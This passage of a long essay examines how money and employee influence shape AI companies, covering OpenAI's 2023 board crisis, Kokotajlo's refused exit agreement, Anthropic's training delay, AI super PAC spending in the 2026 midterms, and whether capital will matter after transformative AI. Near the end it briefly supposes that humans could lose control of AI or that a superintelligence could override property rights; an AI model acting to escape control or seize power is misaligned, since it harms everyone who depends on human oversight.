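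That argument was reasonable in 2024, when the founders did not yet have extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described those votes as a first for the company's leaders. Just before the listing, the common shareholders still elected two directors, both Amodeis, so a founder who gave her shares to a charity could have given away votes that mattered. Since the listing, the argument justifies keeping only 2% of the shares. The new structure doesn't affect Karnofsky's other reasons, including that the decision was his wife's and that he couldn't claim to be impartial about her company even if she owned none of it.

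### How OpenAI's staff overruled its board

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had complete formal control of the company, and they lost it in four days. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, so investors could not vote them out. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

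Investors and senior staff spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter in which they told the directors to resign and reinstate both men, and said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft. About 500 people had signed it at the start of the day, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees had signed by the end. By late Tuesday the directors had agreed to take Altman back, and most of those who had dismissed him left the board.

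The employees had no vote on any of this, but they had skills that OpenAI couldn't replace, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. One researcher threatening to quit would have been a minor problem for the directors, but the departure of nine-tenths of the staff would have left them with too few people to run the company.

Money is an obvious explanation for the letter. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, so an employee whose shares had been worth $1 million at the earlier price might lose the chance to sell them for about $3 million, or to sell them at all. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

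But nearly everyone signed, so recent hires with little to sell must have signed too. Microsoft also promised to match the signers' pay, so they had less to lose by leaving. Loyalty to Altman probably mattered a lot to people who had worked closely with him, and several senior researchers resigned within hours of his dismissal, before the letter existed. It seems less likely that all of the more than 700 signers were that loyal to him.

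Fear that the company would collapse explains the numbers better. Once 500 colleagues had threatened to leave, anyone who stayed could expect to work at a company with no research program and perhaps no future. Signing then made sense even for an employee who thought the directors had been right. The clearest case is Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. By Monday he had signed the letter, saying he regretted his part and wanted to reunite the company.

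These motives overlap, since OpenAI's collapse would also have made everybody's shares worthless. Giving each motive a percentage would be misleading, but the first few hundred people plausibly signed for money and out of loyalty, and many of the rest out of fear.

An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal, though Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened. The crisis is often remembered as a fight between safety and profit, but it may not have directly tested whether safety can win inside a company. Whatever the cause, a future board that wants to stop a dangerous project will have to deal with employees who can leave and whose savings depend on the share price.

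OpenAI has since given some of its overseers stronger formal powers. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee in the nonprofit can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the commercial one. An internal advisory group also assesses each model's risks, but it only makes recommendations, and Altman or someone he designates decides. A safety researcher in that group has a formal position from which to be heard, and the committee could back her against Altman if its members were willing to defy him, as the directors did unsuccessfully in 2023.

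### Influence from refusing money

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it neared human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention the agreement. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and estimated that the equity he could lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

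The terms became public in May 2024. Within days Altman apologized, and OpenAI said it would not cancel anybody's vested equity, dropped the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from the promise not to criticize it. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign probably wouldn't have achieved this if it had stayed private. The changes also took press coverage, leaked documents and OpenAI's need to keep recruiting people who would see the news. But somebody had to be free to speak publicly, and Kokotajlo could because he hadn't signed.

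Kokotajlo's audience grew after he left. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario that Vice President JD Vance said he had read. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, and showed the proposal early to the reporters who wrote Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo also explained the plan to a legal audience on a podcast listed in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*.

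The refusal was good evidence that he meant what he said, which is hard for a well-paid employee to provide. It also helped that he had worked at OpenAI and that his 2021 forecast of the next five years of AI had aged well. Most people who quit a company and criticize it don't gain readers in the White House, as he did, so his case is a poor guide to what the next person to resign can expect.

Defenders of the resource argument can also cite Kokotajlo. A researcher with savings can afford to refuse such an agreement, which one with a mortgage and no savings may have to sign. This is a decent argument for having some money outside the company, but not for holding a fortune in company stock, because the stock was what OpenAI could threaten to take away.

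Researchers can also influence companies when they choose where to work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he says, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He gives no examples in the essay, and he has an interest in believing this. The claim is still plausible, because companies that pay researchers so much have good reason to care why they lose them.

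### What employees' letters have achieved

In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's plan to free its business from its nonprofit's control. The next month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The restructuring, completed that October, gave the nonprofit 26% of the business and the power to appoint and remove every director. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the final arrangement gave stronger protections than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

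The signers got much of what they wanted, but two attorneys general with legal power over the restructuring were already examining it, and Musk was suing OpenAI. The former employees could tell the attorneys general what OpenAI had promised recruits, which probably strengthened the officials' case, but the letter probably would not have changed OpenAI's plans if the attorneys general had not been involved.

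In July 2026, current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought the request should be uncontroversial, since companies and governments that don't prepare in advance may find it too late to coordinate. OpenAI issued its own statement agreeing that the world might at some point need to pace AI's advance.

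In September Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title as the letter. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as a call for a slowdown. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. The timing is consistent with the letter having had some effect, but Amodei may have been planning the essay anyway, and a chief executive who already agrees with his staff is easy to persuade. The letter may have mattered more at companies whose leaders were less keen, by making it normal for their employees to express such views under their own names.

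### Do safety staff have influence when it costs the company?

Many skeptics think safety staff get their way only until they threaten the company's commercial position. Everyone involved can be sincere and the safety projects useful, and the company can still drop whatever seriously conflicts with growth. Employees then either find reasons why the decision was for the best or leave.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the skeptics' best example. In July 2023 the company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The team reportedly received far less. Its two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever had lost his standing in the company by voting against Altman, which complicates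 the example, but a commitment that depends on its sponsor's standing is still a weak one.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence for the other side, because few companies would choose to fight the US government shortly before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that defense secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws early in 2026, in a dispute over what the military could use Anthropic's models for. The dispute was still unresolved in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

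Some skeptics see this as a powerful company establishing that the government can't tell it what to do. Skeptics can also point out that Anthropic could afford the fight, since its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. But that argument relies on hindsight, because Anthropic could not have been sure how far the government would go. A better objection is that Amodei made the stand. It is evidence that a chief executive can put a principle ahead of a customer, but it doesn't show much about what a safety researcher could have done if Amodei had wanted to give in.

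The training delay that Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026, is a more direct test. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the company moved its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No incident had forced the delay. Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

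Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, think the delay achieved much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in their model the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of six weeks, though he suspects this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run and continued the rest of its research.

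Lifland rates another measure in the same essay more highly. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. His group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. This short wait would do more than a long one because it would apply to each new model, and the delays would add up.

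One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if so, somebody at the company would probably expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain by the training schedule, but added that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic gave up less of its lead than a six-week pause suggests.

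Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. His own theory makes such claims difficult to check. He believes that responsible conduct attracts researchers and customers and so pushes rivals to copy it. If he is right, the company often benefits later from a sacrifice, and skeptics will then say that it was never a sacrifice. Settling the question requires knowing what the company expected when it decided, which outsiders rarely do. Anthropic's prospectus provides some evidence. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that pacing must apply to the whole industry and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research. A month later the company unilaterally delayed a training run, which went somewhat further than it had told investors to expect, but it did not give up the plan described there.

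On this evidence, the skeptics are roughly right that staff influence has a limit, but they tend to underrate what staff can do within it. Companies resist delaying a release much more than they resist giving a safety team some chips and salaries, so a team that asks for those resources can often get them. The resulting research can be useful even if, as skeptics reply, the company is buying good publicity cheaply.

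The sums involved are large by the standards of philanthropy. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company will spend this over years, mostly on serving customers and training products. But a thousandth of it is $800 million, about eight years of Coefficient Giving's recent spending on transformative AI. A researcher who persuaded Anthropic to move that thousandth to good safety work would redirect more money than nearly any of her colleagues will ever own, though the work would still have to be worth doing on the company's terms.

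## Has money from the AI industry changed elections and laws?

In the 2026 US midterms, some of the richest people in AI spent money on opposite sides of the debate over new AI laws. These elections are a fairly good test of whether money can influence AI's development through politics, because super PACs must report their spending and the results are public.

### Who paid, and what they wanted

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Its backers say the US needs this approach to compete with China. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reports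 that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million by April 2026. The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's. Greg Brockman has described his political spending as serving OpenAI's mission, so he is a clear example of someone acting on the resource argument.

Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded a rival network, Public First, which supports safety standards, transparency rules and states' freedom to set their own. Anthropic gave the nonprofit at its center, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has barred the group from using the company's money on elections. The restriction has less effect than it seems to, because Public First Action had raised at least $50 million in all and could pay for policy work with Anthropic's money while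 sending other donors' money to its super PACs. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter. The nonprofit doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whose money that was.

Personal gifts on this side were much smaller. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's bipartisan super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million. The super PAC raised $3.4 million in total that quarter, about a seventh of what the Brockmans had given to the other side. A few thousand newly rich employees could reverse that ratio, but most of them couldn't yet sell their shares during this election.

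### The Manhattan primary

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member and former engineer at the data analysis company Palantir. He wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety, and then ran for Congress in New York's 12th District. The seat was open and safely Democratic, so the primary on June 23, 2026, would effectively decide the winner. NOTUS reports that Bores was Leading the Future's first target.

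An early ad against Bores attacked laws like the RAISE Act, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. Later ads brought up Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 to help Bores win his assembly seat in 2022. News Times (2026) quotes one of them: "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" The network behind the ads wanted light regulation, but the later ads appealed to voters who wanted AI to be safe, which suggests the network didn't think its real position would win many votes in Manhattan.

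Published totals for the race differ, mainly because they cover different committees. Leading the Future spent a little over $8.1 million against Bores. Sledge found in federal filings that the two main networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. Stan puts Public First's spending at about $15 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* also lists two smaller committees on Bores's side, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC. With these included, his supporters spent nearly $19 million, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The best estimate is $8 million against him and $19 million for him, a total of about $27 million. The Information rounds this up to nearly $30 million.

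AI employees also gave directly to Bores's campaign. By early June, Transformer had counted 56 contributions from Anthropic employees, worth $186,000, and 21 from OpenAI employees, worth $57,500, even though OpenAI's president was paying to defeat him. News Times mentions a pro-Bores super PAC whose two largest backers were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee. This was probably Dream NYC, which had spent about $580,000 by early June. The super PAC is the clearest case in these elections of ordinary AI employees, rather than executives, pooling their money to change who makes the law.

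Bores lost by about 5,000 votes to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, who won with 39%. Leading the Future's ads would have decided the race if they had moved about 2,500 people from Bores to Lasher. But Rogelberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher was already expected to win and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores also had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him.

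The ads may even have helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode AI, says that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in telling other candidates that they can survive such attacks. His account is plausible, but the $19 million spent in Bores's favor could also explain much of the rise. Polls don't settle the question either. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that when the two networks shared their own surveys in March, Public First's showed Bores ahead and Leading the Future's did not.

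The result mattered much less for AI policy than the spending suggests. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on building data centers and campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future disliked the RAISE Act and helped defeat Bores, who wrote it, but the winner was one of its co-sponsors. Public First's donors lost a computer engineer who would probably have made AI his main subject in Congress, but they still got a vote for most of what they wanted. Bores's supporters had spent about as much as Coefficient Giving spends on transformative AI every ten weeks.

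### Why a high win rate means little

Bores's defeat was unusual, because candidates the two networks backed nearly always won their primaries. According to a news article posted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's.

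These records would be impressive if the races had been close. Suppose a committee supports 20 candidates, of whom 18 are in safe seats with a 98% chance of winning and two are in even races. If the committee's money has no effect, it should expect 18.6 wins, a win rate of 93%. If the money works well and raises the chance of winning each even race from 50% to 60%, it should expect 18.8 wins, or 94%, which is too small a difference to show whether the money had an effect.

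A committee that put the same skill into 20 even races would win only 12 of them on average, or 60%. But that is two more than its side would otherwise have won, ten times the gain made by the committee with the 94% record.

Political committees have reasons to back candidates who are certain to win. Doing so may earn goodwill, and it improves the record that the committee later shows to nervous politicians. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) documents this pattern for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, which spent no money on AI. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, then advertised a success rate of about 92%.

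### The November results

Stan reports White's count that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle. Much of this went into primaries, and the super PACs became more cautious afterwards. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly backing candidates in safe seats.

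The competitive races are more informative. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists twelve that had a winner by November 4, nine of which had attracted AI money. The table shows only the AI money in those nine races, and some of that money dates from the primaries.

| Race | Main AI spending | Result for the side the money helped |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, mainly from Leading the Future | Lost |
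| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques from Public First | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Lost |
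| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants stronger AI rules | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans; $977,000 from You Can Push Back for his opponent, Manny Rutinel | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts from Public First | Won |

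The side backed by AI money lost six of these races and won two, and AI money backed both sides in North Carolina. Leading the Future spent more on Graham than on any other candidate, and her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". But every candidate in the table who lost was a Republican, and Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). The losing candidates might all have lost without any AI money, or lost by more. A win-loss record alone doesn't prove whether the spending worked, in either competitive races or safe seats.

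The best-known spending figures for these elections combine AI and cryptocurrency money, and most of it is from cryptocurrency. White's total of $250 million covers both industries, as does the $74.7 million she counts as spent on the losing side of competitive races. More than $64 million of that $74.7 million was crypto money spent on one Senate race in Ohio, which Sherrod Brown won despite the spending.

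### What donors can gain when their candidate loses

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these networks are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future shows legislators that it will attack anyone who pushes for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First shows that someone will defend them. If so, the $8 million spent against Bores might have been worthwhile even if it didn't change any votes in Manhattan, provided that legislators elsewhere noticed and chose not to regulate AI.

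This kind of influence is hard to detect, since a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. Most of the visible evidence is against it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, made AI super PACs a theme of his campaign and won his race for the state senate. Brown's return to the Senate also gives legislators less reason to fear Fairshake, which had taken credit for removing him in 2024. However, Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and a legislator with a difficult race in 2028 may not find Brown's example very reassuring.

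Spending can also make an issue more prominent. Bores said that the money spent on his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). But when the polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed more than 6,000 people, it found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, even though it had risen more than any other. Greater prominence probably helps Public First more than its rival, because 57% of voters in an NBC News poll that March thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

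Donors may also get easier access to politicians. The best evidence comes from an experiment unrelated to AI, which the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016. An advocacy organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet members who lived in the district and had donated to political campaigns. It told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that "local campaign donors" would attend, and told the rest to expect "local constituents". The requests were otherwise alike, so only the word "donors" or chance could explain a difference in who agreed to meet them.

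The member of Congress or the chief of staff was available in 12.5% of the offices that expected donors and 2.4% of those that expected constituents. When Kalla and Broockman also counted other senior staff, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%. The first two percentages represent only about eight and three offices, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the experiment is much stronger evidence than a list of donors who got meetings.

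Kalla and Broockman's experiment didn't show whether the meetings changed any votes. It also tested the effect of being known as a donor, not the effect of giving $10 million, and super PAC donors don't give to the candidate at all. Very large donors presumably get more access than the people in the experiment did, though no randomized experiment has tested this. An AI researcher might get a meeting for her expertise without donating, and the experiment didn't compare donors with experts.

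### Did the money provoke a backlash?

The spending provoked more spending. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future's founders were responding to Anthropic's support for state AI laws, and Public First's founders were responding to Leading the Future. This fits the AI researcher Richard Ngo's claim that seeking power provokes resistance. Opposing donations also make each donation less effective, because money that draws an equal sum from the other side may leave the balance unchanged. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes White as saying the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

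It is less clear whether the spending turned the public against AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centers and systems that might take their jobs. People would have had these worries without any super PACs. On election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and ads about Alex Bores can't have swayed many of them. AI's unpopularity probably limited the spending's effect more than the spending contributed to that unpopularity. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

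The money did give candidates such as Fiefia and Lasher something to campaign against. Concealment could give candidates more to criticize. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis, Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this breaks disclosure rules.

### Can anyone trace an AI law to this spending?

So far, nobody can point to an AI law that these donations produced or stopped. Leading the Future mainly wants a national framework that overrides state laws, and Congress has not passed one. The Senate had already removed such an override from a bill (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after Leading the Future had begun its campaign against Bores.

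Defenders of political spending can reply that it is too early to judge. The article posted by Lieu's office treats cryptocurrency as the precedent. Fairshake spent about $200 million in the 2024 elections, and Congress later passed a major bill that the industry wanted. But the same elections also brought in a president who had promised to support cryptocurrency, so the bill can't be credited to Fairshake alone. The Congress elected in November 2026 first meets in January 2027. If it votes on overriding state AI laws, researchers will have a better test, because they can compare members who received AI money with similar members who didn't. That comparison would still be imperfect, since the networks chose candidates who already tended to agree with them.

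Lobbying has changed the text of AI bills more clearly than election spending has. In 2024 Anthropic objected to parts of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that would have let the state act against a company before any harm had occurred. It lobbied for a looser approach based on liability for outcomes, and gave the amended bill tentative support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, calling it too strict, and later signed SB 53, a much weaker law that mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. Lobbying costs money, but legislators listened to Anthropic largely because it builds the technology. Shaw cites Anthropic's work on SB 1047 as evidence that the company resists regulation that would constrain it.

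## Will money still matter after transformative AI?

So far, AI donors and employees have spent their money in an ordinary economy, where it can pay for researchers' work. Many people in the industry expect that economy to end, and both sides of the debate over the resource argument try to use this expectation to support their position.

Even if transformative AI makes money worthless, people can still spend it in the years before that happens. A researcher who expects money to lose its value in 2035 can still live in an expensive house for eight years, so she can't rebut an accusation of greed by citing that expectation. A critic might ask why she works so hard to collect money she expects to become worthless, but she can use it to fund alignment research or political ads in the meantime. The resource argument still applies as long as money can affect AI before the transition, even if it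 buys nothing afterwards.

But if a researcher believes in post-scarcity and is sure that her shares will be worthless in 2035, she should plan to spend them by then on things she cares about. If she predicts abundance and has no such plan, the critic's question is fair. She could reply that she isn't sure, and keeps some savings in case money holds its value. That is a sensible hedge, but it gives up her original defence, because she now has a selfish reason to want money.

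Post-scarcity is a much stronger prediction than transformative AI. AI only has to change society as much as the industrial revolution did to count as transformative, and people kept using money afterward.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2012) argued in *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money* that three things would stay scarce even in a world of great abundance: land on Earth, influence over public policy, and "intelligent matter", meaning brains and thinking machines. People who can make themselves cleverer by buying more intelligent matter may never feel they have enough. Hibbard also listed usable energy, certain chemical elements and paintings by Vermeer as scarce. He was responding to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had written that advanced manufacturing would make money obsolete. If Hibbard is right about policy, money could still buy some influence over how governments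 regulate AI after the transition.

OpenAI has been less sure. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, OpenAI used its for-profit company's operating agreement to advise investors to treat their investment as a kind of donation, because money's role might be hard to predict once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. This is a warning about uncertainty, and disclaimers also protect companies from lawsuits. Investors don't seem to have read it as a forecast that money would be worthless, since Microsoft alone put in $10 billion in 2023. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus includes a grimmer warning, that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares less than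 a month later.

### Why capital could become more powerful

The blogger Rudolf L thinks that money will matter more than ever once AI can do nearly all human work. His argument starts from the difficulty of buying talent today. A rich person who wants results has to hire good people, but talent is rare and hard to recognize in a field one doesn't understand, and the most talented people often care more about their own projects than about pay. His example is Jeff Bezos, who had $4.7 billion in 2000, the year he founded the rocket company Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later and achieved far more. A reader objected that SpaceX never had less money than Blue Origin, which weakens the example somewhat, but most employers would recognize the difficulty of hiring talented people.

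AI would make it much easier to turn money into results. If one AI system is as good as the best human researcher, anyone who can pay for the chips can run thousands of copies of it, and the copies won't leave to start a rival company. People who have only their labor to sell would lose bargaining power, including with governments, which now depend on them to pay taxes, staff armies and keep the economy growing. Poor but brilliant founders would rarely overtake rich incumbents, because investors could start hundreds of AI-run companies without them. Rudolf concludes that whoever owns a lot of capital at that point could keep the advantage permanently.

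*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives an economic reason to expect this. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as the rich have accumulated capital, each extra unit has earned less, and wages have risen because workers had more to work with. This has kept capital's share of income in developed countries between about 20% and 40%. Robots that can do every job don't need human workers, so extra robots stay useful, and the share of income that goes to their owners approaches 100%.

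Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same proportion and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich also save more and earn better returns, the gap would keep widening. Without a steep global tax on capital, the people who were wealthiest at the transition and saved the most afterwards would end up owning nearly everything.

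Trammell later qualified this. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that some goods, such as concerts, are "human-intrinsic" because people partly want the human performers. If rich people spend much of their income on goods like these, workers would keep some share of it. That would make the future less unequal but wouldn't make an AI researcher's savings less useful to her.

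Rudolf thought that if people without fortunes are about to lose their chance to change the world, they should use it while they have it. He did not advise his readers to get rich. He wrote that he would be sad if his essay led them to take jobs in finance, and slightly sad if someone with an ambitious plan for AI joined Anthropic to build up capital instead.

### Why saving for afterwards could still be a mistake

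Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, replied to Rudolf that people who say money won't matter are usually talking about strategy. They mean that saving money in order to spend it after AGI is a bad plan, and it can be a bad plan even if people still use money. He gave four main reasons:

- **There may be no money.** A government or an AI system could plan the whole economy and decide who gets what.
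- **Old wealth may not carry over.** Humans could lose control of AI, or a war over it could kill the saver. The people in charge could also redistribute wealth, either to everybody or to their friends.
- **Personal wants are limited.** After an enormous boom, a small sum might buy everything a person could enjoy. Owning a whole planet isn't much better than owning half of one.
- **Altruistic money will face more competition.** People currently spend billions of dollars on influencing AI, but are saving something like $100 trillion that they will carry into the world after it.

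A reader challenged the point about personal wants, arguing that money might buy a longer life and that twice as much life may be nearly twice as good. Kokotajlo agreed that this would make large savings valuable to someone who wanted to live for an extremely long time, unless governments guaranteed everyone a long life. The point about competition matters more to the resource argument because it is the only one that applies specifically to people who want money to do good.

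Rudolf and Kokotajlo disagreed less than it had seemed. Rudolf accepted that Kokotajlo was probably right about individuals, and said he had never meant to recommend saving. He had been writing about what happens to ordinary people when states no longer need their work. He still thought charitable foundations should consider holding some money back, because it may soon buy much more.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts the forecast itself. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he lists eight reasons why today's inequality might not become permanent. AI could kill everyone, or rule so benevolently that property stops mattering. Governments could tax the rich, and the rich could divide their fortunes among enormous numbers of children. People could settle on other planets among neighbors as rich as themselves, or move into virtual worlds where anyone can be a king. There might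 be little left to buy except prestige goods.

His remaining reason is that if investments grow fast enough, the biggest gap might be between people who were alive at the start and those born centuries later. Suppose everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million a year later. Alexander admits that a return that high is close to science fiction, but if it happened, a researcher would hardly need a fortune in Anthropic shares to be comfortable.

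Alexander returned to the subject in January 2026, when young people in San Francisco were worrying about the "permanent underclass", with *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He describes a takeover by a few rich people as a "tiny shoreline" between two much larger regions of possible outcomes, total annihilation and post-scarcity. He also argues that if the next few years are the last chance to get rich, they must be the last chance to influence the world too, because anyone who can change the world can find somebody willing to pay for it. He concludes that a well-off engineer should use those years to do something that matters.

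This argument works well against people who want money for themselves, but a defender of the resource argument can accept nearly all of it and say she is getting rich to do something that matters. Alexander also suggests that even the losers would be fine, since Dario Amodei has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to people less fortunate. One reader thought this relied too heavily on the rich staying generous to strangers through huge, unpredictable cultural changes.

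### What a researcher's savings would buy

Suppose a researcher keeps $10 million until after the transition. If AI has killed everyone by then, the money is worthless. A 10% chance of this, the figure Jasmine Sun heard from lab researchers, reduces the expected value of her savings by a tenth. That gives her a strong reason to spend money on lowering the risk if she knows how, though not, by itself, to stop saving.

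#### Rule by whoever controls the AI

Powerful AI might leave a few people, or the AI itself, able to ignore everyone else's property rights. The blog post *on owning galaxies* argues that property rights are only entries in government databases, backed by force, and that a superintelligence would have more force than any government. The Aztecs had plenty of gold, but it didn't protect them from the Spanish. The post also argues that a well-meaning superintelligence would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it arrived.

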